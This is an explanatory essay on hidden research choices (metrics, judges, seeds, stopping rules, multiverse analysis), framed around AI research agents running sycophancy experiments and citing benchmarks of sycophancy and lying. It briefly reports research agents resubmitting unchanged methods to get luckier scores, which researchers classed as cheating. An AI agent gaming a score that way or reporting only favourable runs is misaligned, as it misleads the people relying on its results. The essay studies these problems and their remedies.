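# Research decisions hidden in experiment design and implementation, and what happens when AI makes them

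## What is decided between a research question and a result

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices in designing, running and analysing a study that the research question does not settle. In a drug trial, they include which patients to enrol, which symptom to measure and how long to wait before measuring it. Published papers mention some of these choices and omit many others. These omissions matter because two careful people can start from the same question, make different choices for good reasons, and reach opposite conclusions. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence (AI) research, because the companies that build AI systems have begun to use those systems to run experiments, and whoever runs an experiment makes many of these choices.

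### One instruction

Suppose a manager at an AI company asks a researcher to "find out whether training method M makes the model less sycophantic." The model is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to reply to what people type. A sycophantic model agrees with users even when they are wrong. If a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks whether this is true, it says yes. Method M is a kind of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change its behaviour. The examples might be several thousand conversations in which the user is mistaken and the reply politely corrects the mistake.

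The instruction is clear enough for the researcher to start work immediately, but she still has to decide which behaviour counts as sycophancy. A model can give way when a user asserts something false, drop a correct answer because the user asked "are you sure?", or praise a bad poem because the user wrote it. All three fit the ordinary sense of the word, and a method that fixes one may not fix the others.

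She also needs a metric, the rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number. The number is meant to capture a property called the construct, which here is sycophancy. She could count how often the model gives a wrong answer after the user has suggested it. Or she could ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and measure how far accuracy falls. Suppose that before training the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked neutrally and 50 with the opinion attached, and that after training the figures are 60 and 50. The first metric hasn't changed, because the model still gives 50 wrong answers when the opinion is attached. The fall in accuracy has shrunk from 30 questions to 10, so M looks like a success by the second metric, although it has only made the model worse at answering questions asked neutrally.

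She can take the test questions from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets different groups compare results, or write her own. She also chooses how to word the prompts, the text she gives the model. "I think it's 1912, but I'm not sure" puts less pressure on a model than "I teach this period and it's 1912." The model replies in free text, which can be graded by a person, a program that searches for the right date, or a second language model acting as judge. One judge could count "You make a good point, though most sources give a different year" as a correction, and another could count it as flattery.

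"Less sycophantic" also requires a baseline to compare M against. She could use the model as it was before M, the same model with a one-line instruction to be honest, or a rival training method. If she picks a rival method, she has to decide how much effort to spend tuning its settings.

A training run also depends on random events, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines these events, so two runs of M that differ only in the seed produce somewhat different models. The researcher has to decide how many models to train and when to stop adding runs, questions and variants of M. If one model comes out of training contradicting every user, including those who are right, she can discard it as a botched run or keep it as evidence about M. Finally, she chooses whether to report the average run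 or the best one, and whether to report every metric she tried or only the one she ended with.

### What the statistics add

Suppose the original model gives way on 60 of 200 test questions, or 30%, and the model trained with M on 44 of 200, or 22%. Part of that gap could be luck in which questions she picked. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For the original model, the usual 95% interval runs from about 24% to 36%. If researchers repeatedly drew new samples of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if M had no effect. Here it is about 0.07. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so she would report no significant effect.

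With 400 questions and the same two percentages, the p-value would be about 0.01 and she would report that M works. These figures come from a test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Because both models answered the same questions, she could instead choose a test that compares them question by question, which could give a different p-value.

A fork is a choice with two or more defensible options. A specification is one complete path through all the forks, from raw material to reported result. Ten forks with only two options each make 1,024 specifications, and each is an attempt to carry out the same one-sentence instruction from the manager.

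### How one team settled the list

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had research agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, including sycophancy. Research agents are AI systems that write code, run experiments and report results over many steps with little human input. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of scores, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring before starting again.

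The researchers fixed a good deal before any agent started, as the settings for sycophancy show.

| Open item | Setting | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Giving up the truth when the user states a belief | Researchers |
| Test questions | Three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on, and one hidden from them | Researchers |
| Judge | Set for each benchmark: a fixed rule, a grading model, or a grade for a whole multi-turn transcript | Researchers |
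| Baseline | The same model before training | Researchers |
| Metric | Share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score that training closes | Researchers |
| Content of method M | Training data and training objective | Agents, within rules |
| Stopping | After 48 hours, or when scores level off | Researchers |
| Discarded runs | Methods that damage general ability; runs with confirmed cheating | Researchers' rules, which software applied |
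| Method taken on to further tests | Among the leaders, the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark | Researchers |

The metric is a single row, but choosing it involves more than one decision. If a model scores 0.60 on a benchmark before training and 0.70 after, and a perfect score is 1, training has closed 0.10 of a possible 0.40, or a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues wanted methods that improve every benchmark, so they combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root. A method that closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero. An ordinary average would give it 0.4, and the agents, which could see the scores, would have had a reason to keep building on it.

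Decisions about random seeds are harder to put in a table. The researchers used three seeds to train each idea that human volunteers had contributed for comparison. They classed it as cheating when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Careful researchers also rerun a method to find out whether a result holds, and the difference is whether they report all the runs or only the best.

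### The division of labour that AI companies describe

Because their results favoured the agents' methods over the volunteers' ideas, Chen and colleagues proposed a general arrangement in which "a human chooses or builds the benchmarks", agents find promising methods in numbers that people cannot match, and people refine what the agents find. Agents are also cheaper, at roughly $4 an hour in computing charges by their estimate, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers.

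Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment from the same research programme, with a similar plan. Nine copies of a Claude model each had a workspace, access to a shared forum and a server that scored every idea. People chose the problem and the score and gave each copy a deliberately vague starting point. The agents proposed ideas, ran and analysed the experiments, and decided what to try next. Anthropic had picked the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and conceded that most problems in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, are much less neat. It also expected the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to evaluation, meaning setting up experiments well enough to trust their results. Much of the sycophancy list is evaluation in this sense.

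OpenAI described a similar division of work in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its account, people choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they decide when a system should be scaled up, paused or released. OpenAI also announced an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

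OpenAI supported the claim about priorities by sorting the text its coding agents produce into six phases of AI research (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and counting the amount in each. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. That is some evidence that people do the planning, but it is a weak measure of who makes the important choices, because an important choice can take very little text. The choice between two metrics, for example, can take up one line in thousands of lines of training code.

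Anthropic published a different measure eleven days later. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company set out to show, among other things, how much of its AI research and development AI itself performs. The headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. The word has a technical meaning here. It comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). The definitions in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* are these:

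- AL3: the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, or "leads": given a high-level prompt, the AI can do most of the task itself, under human supervision.
- AL5: the AI finds the problem, works out what needs doing, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without a human.

Anthropic placed more than 90% of its research and development at the collaborating level or above, and none at AL5. It derived the figures from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the difficulties Anthropic acknowledged included the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

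Outsiders have had limited means of checking. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, though METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted material could also be interpreted in several ways.

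### Direction or execution

All these statements rest on a distinction between deciding what to do and doing it. Anthropic tried to observe this distinction directly in a study of about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that in a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Research direction, in the corresponding sense, means deciding which questions to pursue, what would count as an answer, and which question to take up next.

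The sycophancy instruction is hard to place on either side. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with the career of an employee who first executes tasks that someone else has specified, later receives a goal and designs the approach, and at the most senior level decides which problems are worth working on. The manager's sentence is a goal, so by this comparison choosing the metric, baseline and judge would be part of designing the approach. An AI system that "leads" the task from a high-level prompt could then make all of these choices, subject to whatever the supervisor happens to check. But Chen and colleagues recommend leaving the benchmarks to the human, because they determine what counts as success.

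Whether an agent is only executing a study depends on what has already been decided. In some runs, Chen and colleagues gave an agent one human-written idea, which they called a "research direction", and told it to implement the idea faithfully first, "filling in the details the proposal leaves unspecified". The benchmarks were already in place, so those details concerned the training method. In the manager's instruction, the unspecified details include what sycophancy is and how to tell whether it has gone down. If the manager sends a research agent that one sentence and gets back a number, it is unclear whether the agent has only executed the study or has also set part of its direction.

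## How undisclosed choices produce false findings

A manager who receives only one number cannot tell how many others the researcher could have reported. Psychologists began to take this problem seriously around 2011, after Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that appeared to show students could sense future events. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) put Bem's article first among the events that led their field to examine itself. Other researchers tried to replicate his results and failed. Because Bem had used ordinary methods, the same methods could produce evidence for many other false claims.

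### Four ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which groups to compare, which other variables to adjust for, and whether to combine measures. They blamed false findings on uncertainty about which option is right, combined with the researcher's desire for a significant result. These two conditions often occur together, and neither involves dishonesty. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found that most researchers who analysed reaction times discarded responses that were too fast, but some set the cut-off at 100 milliseconds and others at 300. Cut-offs for responses that were too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. A researcher could defend any of these cut-offs, including one that happens to produce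 a significant result.

Simmons and colleagues used simulated experiments to measure how often undisclosed choices produce false positives, which are apparent effects where none exist. They drew random numbers for two groups of 20 from the same distribution, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. One planned test on such data gives a false positive 5% of the time. The team then let the simulated researcher choose among several analyses and counted how often at least one was significant across 15,000 samples.

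| Freedom the simulated researcher had | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| (a) Test either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| (b) Test at 20 observations per group and, if the result is not significant, add 10 more and test again | 7.7% |
| (c) Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| (d) Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
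| (a) and (b) together | 14.4% |
| (a), (b) and (c) together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

With all four freedoms, the researcher finds a nonexistent effect 60.7% of the time at a significance threshold of 0.05, and still 21.5% of the time at 0.01. The 60.7% rate applies to a researcher who tries every option and accepts any success, so it does not estimate the share of published findings that are false. But Simmons and colleagues left out other common freedoms, such as choosing among more than two outcomes or deciding afterwards that the early data were only a pilot.

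A real experiment produced statistically significant support for the impossible claim that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were 20.1 years old on average and the others were 21.5 (p = 0.040).

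Every sentence of that report was true, and the report met the standards of the time. Simmons and colleagues then published a fuller version, which disclosed that 34 students had taken part and that some had heard a third song, "Hot Potato" by The Wiggles. The experimenters had checked the results after about every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked the students ten other questions, including what the square root of 100 was and how they felt about "the good old days". Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

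Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn proposed disclosure as the remedy. They asked researchers to fix a stopping rule in advance and report it, list every variable and condition, and show the results with excluded observations put back and adjustments removed. They preferred this to a stricter significance threshold because nobody can tell how many choices contributed to a given result, and so how much stricter the threshold should be. They conceded that disclosure within a paper cannot reveal studies that researchers never published. They also asked for at least 20 observations per group, but this advice was misused. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article that cited them as a reason to avoid an unnecessarily large sample.

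### Earlier warnings from economics and psychology

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, described fellow economists who fitted "many, perhaps thousands, of statistical models" and reported the one or few they found pleasing. He called this a specification search. Standard statistical theory assumes that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data, so its guarantees don't hold after such a search.

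Leamer illustrated the point with capital punishment, using murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. He started with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other quantities fixed. When he included every candidate variable, he estimated that each execution deterred 13 murders, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 7. He then asked what estimates analysts with different views of crime could get by choosing which variables were essential and which they could drop or combine.

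An analyst who requires only the punishment variables in the model, and treats the rest as optional, can estimate anywhere from about 1 to about 23 murders prevented per execution. One who also requires the economic variables gets a narrower range, from 10 to 16. But one who attributes murder to poverty, and requires only the economic variables, can get anything from 26 murders prevented to 12 caused. Leamer concluded that inferences about deterrence from these data were too fragile to believe. He wanted researchers to report how their conclusions change with their assumptions, so that readers could see which assumptions a conclusion needs.

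A researcher can also change the hypothesis after seeing the results. *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) named this "hypothesizing after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. Suppose that training method M, the supposed cure for sycophancy, has no overall effect but seems to help with history questions. If the researcher's introduction then predicts an improvement on history questions, readers will believe that her prediction survived a test it might have failed, when it could not have failed because the same results suggested it. Kerr presented survey data suggesting that at least some forms of the practice were common and that many researchers considered them inappropriate.

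### An honest analyst who runs one test

P-hacking is trying several specifications and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. Many researchers accused of it answer, truthfully, that they ran a single analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the p-value can still be invalid in that case. A p-value is calculated over data the study could have produced but did not, so it depends on how the researchers would have analyzed those other data.

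Let y be the data, φ the analyst's choices about exclusions, groups and measures, and T the resulting test statistic. If the analyst fixes φ in advance, the test is T(y; φ), and φ would be the same for any data. A p-hacker computes T for several values of φ on the same data and keeps the best result. In the forking-paths case, the analyst computes only one statistic, T(y; φ(y)), but the choices depend on the data.

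In one of Gelman and Loken's examples, Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test with questions set in either a health-care or a military context. The hypothesis is that context affects how well each party's supporters do. Suppose it has no effect. The analyst plots the scores and sees that the expected pattern is stronger among men. This makes sense to her because she believes men are more ideological, so she runs one test on the men and gets a p-value of 0.04. If the pattern had been stronger among women, she would have reasoned that women are more sensitive to context and tested the women instead.

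Each of these tests has a 5% chance of a false positive. Because she always tests the group with the stronger pattern, she gets a significant result whenever either group would have given one. With groups of equal size, the probability of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the 5% she believes it is. If she were also willing to split people by whether a man or a woman interviewed them, there would be four groups and the rate would be 18.5%, even though she would still run only one test.

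Gelman and Loken describe a published study whose single hypothesis could have been tested in several ways. Beall and Tracy reported in 2013 that women near peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. When Gelman criticised the study, they replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accepted this. But Beall and Tracy had compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while Durante and colleagues, in the same journal that year, had compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. A difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fitted the theory.

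Gelman and Loken's argument depends on what researchers would have done with different data, and they acknowledged that this might seem unfair. They answered that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that nobody collected. They also asked why researchers who really had settled every detail beforehand did not preregister their plans (publish them before collecting data). They had some sympathy for researchers who say that of course their paper would have been different with different data, since papers should report what was found. But such a paper is exploratory, and its p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

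### The arithmetic of selection

If one test has a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 95% chance of avoiding one. The chance that k independent tests all avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

The chance of at least one false positive passes one half at 14 independent tests with a 5% threshold. Machine-learning researchers often skip the significance test and keep the method with the highest score. That score tends to be inflated, even when all the methods are equally good, because the winning method was usually also lucky. The last column below gives the average size of that luck in standard deviations, the usual measure of how far scores spread around their mean. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve.

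| Independent tries | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 |

Suppose a researcher tries ten variants of M, each of which would resist the user's mistake on 70% of all relevant questions. She scores each on its own random set of 200 questions. The scores will spread around 70% with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the best of the ten will average about 75%. With 100 variants, the best will average about 78%. If she tested the winner on 200 new questions, its expected score would be 70% again. Going from 10 tries to 100 adds only about one standard deviation, so most of the gain from luck comes in the first ten tries. Chen and colleagues' rule against resubmitting an unchanged method blocks this kind of gain.

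In practice she would probably score all the variants on the same 200 questions, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together. An easy set of questions, for example, would tend to raise all the scores, and picking the best variant benefits only from luck that the variants don't share. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step, the figures in the last column are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten is about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.5, and the best of 100 is about 1.8 instead of 2.5. At 0.9, the figures are about 0.5 and 0.8.

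Correlation between tests also lowers the chance of a false positive. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair give at least one false positive about 29% of the time, compared with 40% for independent tests. For the same reason, the 1,024 specifications that ten two-way forks produce amount to far fewer than 1,024 independent tries when they all use the same data. But the variants still share any error from the sample. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, every variant's score is too high, and comparing the variants with one another will not reveal it.

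In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2024), Rubin accepts the formula but argues that k should count only the tests on which the stated conclusion rests, however many the researcher ran. (A Type I error is a false positive.) Suppose a researcher looks for a gender difference in liking for ice cream in several European countries and reports only the French result. A claim about Europe would be biased, but the test of the French data would still have a 5% error rate. Rubin accepts that such practices may lead researchers to misinterpret their findings, but he treats this as a theoretical error, separate from statistical error. In *The Costs of HARKing* (2019), he had already disputed the harms that Kerr attributed to hypothesising after the results are known.

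The disagreement is about which repeated studies the error rate should describe. If men and women liked ice cream equally in every country, and every study tested France and reported the result, 5% of the studies would find a difference. But if a reader saw only the countries with significant results, every finding they saw would be false. Rubin is right that the proportion of reported findings that are false is separate from the test's error rate, but a manager deciding whether to believe a reported success needs to know that proportion.

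### Stopping when the gap looks clear

Optional stopping means deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far. Simmons and his coauthors cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to having done it. They also report that many of their own colleagues thought it harmless.

"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports simulations of researchers who test their data repeatedly and stop when the result is significant. A researcher who starts with 10 observations in each of two groups that do not differ, then tests again after each additional observation per group, up to 50 per group, will report a false effect 22.1% of the time. Starting with 20 per group lowers the rate to 16.3%, and also waiting for 20 more observations per group between tests lowers it to 10.4%. The p-value moves up and down as data arrive, even when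 there is no effect. A researcher who tests repeatedly can stop whenever it falls below 0.05, while one who tests once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, has to accept whatever value she gets. With no upper limit on the sample, the p-value would eventually fall below 0.05.

In machine learning, each observation may be a whole training run. Suppose the researcher trains the original model and the M version with five random seeds each and finds M slightly ahead, with a p-value of 0.20. Five more seeds each bring it to 0.11, and another five to 0.04. She stops and reports a significant improvement over 15 seeds, which looks like plenty. If she was prepared to go on to 25, she had five chances to find a significant result. When M does nothing, at least one of five equally spaced tests will show a significant difference in either direction about 14% of the time, assuming she knows how much results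 vary between runs. She is also likely to overestimate M's benefit, because she stopped when chance favored M. Some researchers run no test and add seeds until two curves on a graph look separate, in which case nobody can calculate the error rate.

More seeds give better evidence, but stopping when the result is significant and adding seeds when it isn't raises the false-positive rate. The researcher could avoid this by fixing the number of seeds at the start. She could also check the results as they come in and use a stricter significance threshold at each check, as some medical trials do. With five checks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

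The cost of running experiments used to limit this behaviour. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares psychology experiments on people with experiments on AI systems. Recruiting and paying human participants discourages researchers from trying every variation, whereas running another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro warns that researchers can easily rerun, filter or "stabilise" the outputs until they match expectations, and that published papers may contain no trace of this.

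### Running every defensible path

When experiments take few resources to run, researchers can also try every variation openly. In a multiverse analysis, they list the defensible options for each decision, run every combination and report all the results. In *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication*, Gelman (2024) describes how Steegen and colleagues counted the options in research on fertility and behaviour. Earlier studies had used five ways to assess fertility, three to define the start of the menstrual cycle and three to categorise relationships. Together with the other choices, these gave 168 combinations.

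A specification curve plots such results from lowest to highest and marks underneath which choices produced each one. If all the negative estimates sit above the same choice, a reader can see that the conclusion depends on it. Researchers can also test the whole curve at once. They shuffle the group labels to remove any real effect, recompute every specification, and repeat this many times to see how often the shuffled data give a curve as lopsided as the real one.

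Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary first number to pull later estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 specifications that varied the model family, the instructions, the distance and delivery of the anchor, the questions and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Depending on the specification, a researcher could have concluded that language models anchor as people do or that they do the reverse. Such a researcher could even have reported the same finding in three models from different families, which would look like a robustness check although the researcher had selected it from a much larger set.

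A multiverse counts every specification equally, including bad ones. Suppose M really does reduce the share of questions on which the model gives way by 8 percentage points. The researcher crosses two judges, two sets of prompts and two ways of handling unclear replies, which makes eight specifications. One judge grades almost any polite reply as a correction, so it cannot detect a change. The four specifications that use this judge find an effect of about zero, and the other four find about 8 points. The average is 4 points and half the specifications find almost no effect, but only because one judge is faulty. A flawed metric can also create a false effect, and if the researcher combines it with 50 harmless ways of cleaning the data, she gets 50 specifications that all find that effect. The share of specifications that find an effect is therefore not the probability that the effect is real.

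Removing bad specifications before the analysis works only if people agree on which are bad, and someone who wants a particular answer can shape the list of specifications as easily as a single analysis. The list also reflects one team's view of what is defensible. Many-analysts studies address this limitation by giving the same data to independent teams. Gelman recommends running all the comparisons of interest and analysing them together in a multilevel model, which uses information from the other comparisons to estimate each one. That is better than reporting only the best result, but it would not identify a judge that cannot tell a correction from flattery.

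Leamer's approach reports the range of results that each set of assumptions allows instead of averaging them, so the disagreement stays visible. Angrist and Pischke reviewed his proposals in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010) and judged that this kind of sensitivity analysis had helped their field but not transformed it. They gave more credit to better research design, meaning real or natural experiments that isolate a cause. The equivalent for M would be to find out which judge works. The researcher could have people carefully grade a sample of the model's replies and compare both judges with those grades. The half of the multiverse that uses the other judge would then no longer be defensible.

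## The metric as a working definition of an alignment property

Having people grade a sample of replies would show the researcher which of her two judges can recognise a correction, but not whether failing to correct the user is what the manager meant by "sycophantic". A judge could agree with the human graders on every reply even if the question they were all given covered only part of the property.

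Operationalisation turns a construct into a procedure that produces a number. For sycophancy, the procedure might be to ask a model 200 history questions, each with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and count the wrong answers. Construct validity is the extent to which that number supports conclusions about the construct. A metric lacks it if it leaves out part of the construct or responds to something else. The history questions leave out praise for bad poems, and the count of wrong answers also rises when the model knows less history. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which Bean and colleagues found widespread patterns that undermine construct validity.

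With use, a metric gradually replaces the property it was meant to measure. A researcher writes in her methods section that she measured sycophancy as the share of 200 questions on which the model adopts the user's mistake, but her abstract has room only for "M reduces sycophancy by 8 points". The next team uses the same questions so that it can compare its method with hers. After several such papers, a method that stops the model flattering people but doesn't change this score is not counted as progress. Optimisation has the same effect more quickly. A research agent that keeps only the changes that improve the score is searching for whatever the score rewards, whether or not the model becomes less sycophantic in general.

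### Why alignment research works on proxies

A shop that tests a new recommendation system can later check the test score against what customers buy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research lacks such a check for its most important outcome, whether a deployed system takes harmful actions that nobody intended. Researchers cannot safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious damage and see what happens, so they study proxies: honesty tests, weaker models deliberately trained to have a fault, and probes that read a model's internal signals. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on the proxy implies about the deployed system. Reasonable experts can disagree about that, and there is no known correct answer to check their judgments against.

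Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute contrast this with capabilities research, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. They concede that whole sciences have held mistaken beliefs for decades and recovered because later experiments exposed the errors. In alignment, researchers might discover the error only after a misaligned system is deployed.

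The argument is stronger for some faults than for others. OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model in 2025 after the public complained about its sycophancy, so deployment did lead to a correction there, and the harm was tolerable. The argument is much stronger for a fault that a system would show rarely, or only once it could do serious harm. For those faults, nearly everything depends on the choice of proxy.

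### Caving on facts and protecting feelings

Most early sycophancy tests compared a model's reply with a known truth. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests cannot handle requests for advice, where the user's assumptions are often unstated and no reference answer exists. In one example, a person asked an online forum whether they were wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. The top answer was yes. GPT-4o told the same person that they were not at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable", a reply that is hard to fault on factual grounds.

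Cheng and colleagues defined social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers five behaviours: comforting the user without criticism, endorsing conduct that other people condemn, hedging, suggesting steps that change nothing in the user's situation, and accepting the premise of the question. On 3,027 requests for advice, eight language models gave emotional validation 76% of the time on average, compared with 22% for human advisers. The models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the human advisers.

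The ranking of models also changed. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT and GPT-4o was among the most. According to Cheng and colleagues, the order was reversed on SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model changes its answer when the user objects. They concluded that the two kinds of sycophancy are not correlated, which is too strong for a comparison of a few models across separate papers. Gemini may also have scored low because it tends to blame writers whether or not they are at fault, which would lower its score on a test that counts only undeserved approval. When it had to give a one-word verdict on forum posts whose writers the community had cleared, it blamed the writer 47% of the time, more than any other model.

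Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, because they ran three benchmarks on the same models. They tested three families of open models at successive stages of training. The table gives sycophancy scores, in per cent, for the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the finished model.

| Model | Abandons a correct answer when the user objects (SycEval) | Agrees with the user's stated opinion (Perez and colleagues) | Preserves the user's face (ELEPHANT) |
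|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

Training made all three models less sycophantic on one benchmark and more sycophantic on the other two. Base models are hard to test because they often ramble or invent their own questions, and Yang and colleagues had to filter out incoherent replies. But some disagreement remains when the comparison starts after the models have learned to follow instructions. From that stage to the end of training, Tülu 3's sycophancy fell by 5.2 points on SycEval, rose by 8.7 on the opinion test and barely changed on ELEPHANT.

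Part of the rise on ELEPHANT may reflect politeness. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a model write 50 pairs of replies to people asking for advice. Both replies in a pair opened with the same warm sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the evidence supported and the other took the user's side. ELEPHANT's scorer for emotional validation flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Its scorer for accepted framing did better, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when Pulipaka and colleagues varied the style of the replies, that scorer flagged at least 70% of the correct replies in every style.

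Yang and colleagues computed their ELEPHANT figure as the average of four sub-scores, two of which measure emotional validation on different sets of posts. So half the weight is on a measure that doesn't distinguish kindness from flattery. A base model that hasn't learned to open with a sympathetic sentence would score low on it at first, and its score would rise as training taught it to be polite.

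Pulipaka and colleagues also tested what would happen if someone optimised for ELEPHANT, by instructing a model to show no sympathy, use only imperatives and challenge the user's premise wherever possible. They collected 200 replies. When one person feared that colleagues would dismiss them for their looks, the reply began by telling them to "stop treating your appearance as the main explanation". ELEPHANT's scorers flagged 2.5% of the replies for validation, none for hedging and 19% for accepting the user's framing, which is close to a perfect result. A separate judge, which scored whether each reply acknowledged what the person had shared, failed 56.5%.

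That judge applies Pulipaka and colleagues' own rules, and they do not claim that its scores are the truth. Cheng and colleagues compared models with human advisers, who comforted people in 22% of cases, so they did not set zero as the goal either. A researcher who aimed for the human rate would have no reason to prefer the cold replies. The problem arises when someone drops the human comparison and treats lower scores as better, as a leaderboard or a training procedure normally would.

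Safety evaluations often report an even simpler measure, whether the model refused a request. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had a language model grade 8,830 replies from Google's Gemini models for both refusal and sycophancy. The refusal verdict explained 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores. Many of the prompts asked for nothing harmful, so refusal was hardly relevant to them.

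### False statements and lies

Suppose a model drafting a press statement writes that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 4%, when it was 11.4%. An evaluator who counts false statements records one failure. Whether the model deceived anyone depends on what it would have answered without the pressure of the assignment. If it answers 11.4% to a neutral question, it had the information to reject what it wrote, but if it answers 4% again, it was mistaken.

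Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this distinction. They define a lie as a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. A statement of belief is inaccurate if B differs from the ground truth T. The test has three steps:

- The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate a fact, and separately answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
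- A judge model translates each reply into a definite answer, such as "11.4%" or "no clear answer". If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief on the matter.
- A program compares S with B to score honesty, and B with T to score accuracy.

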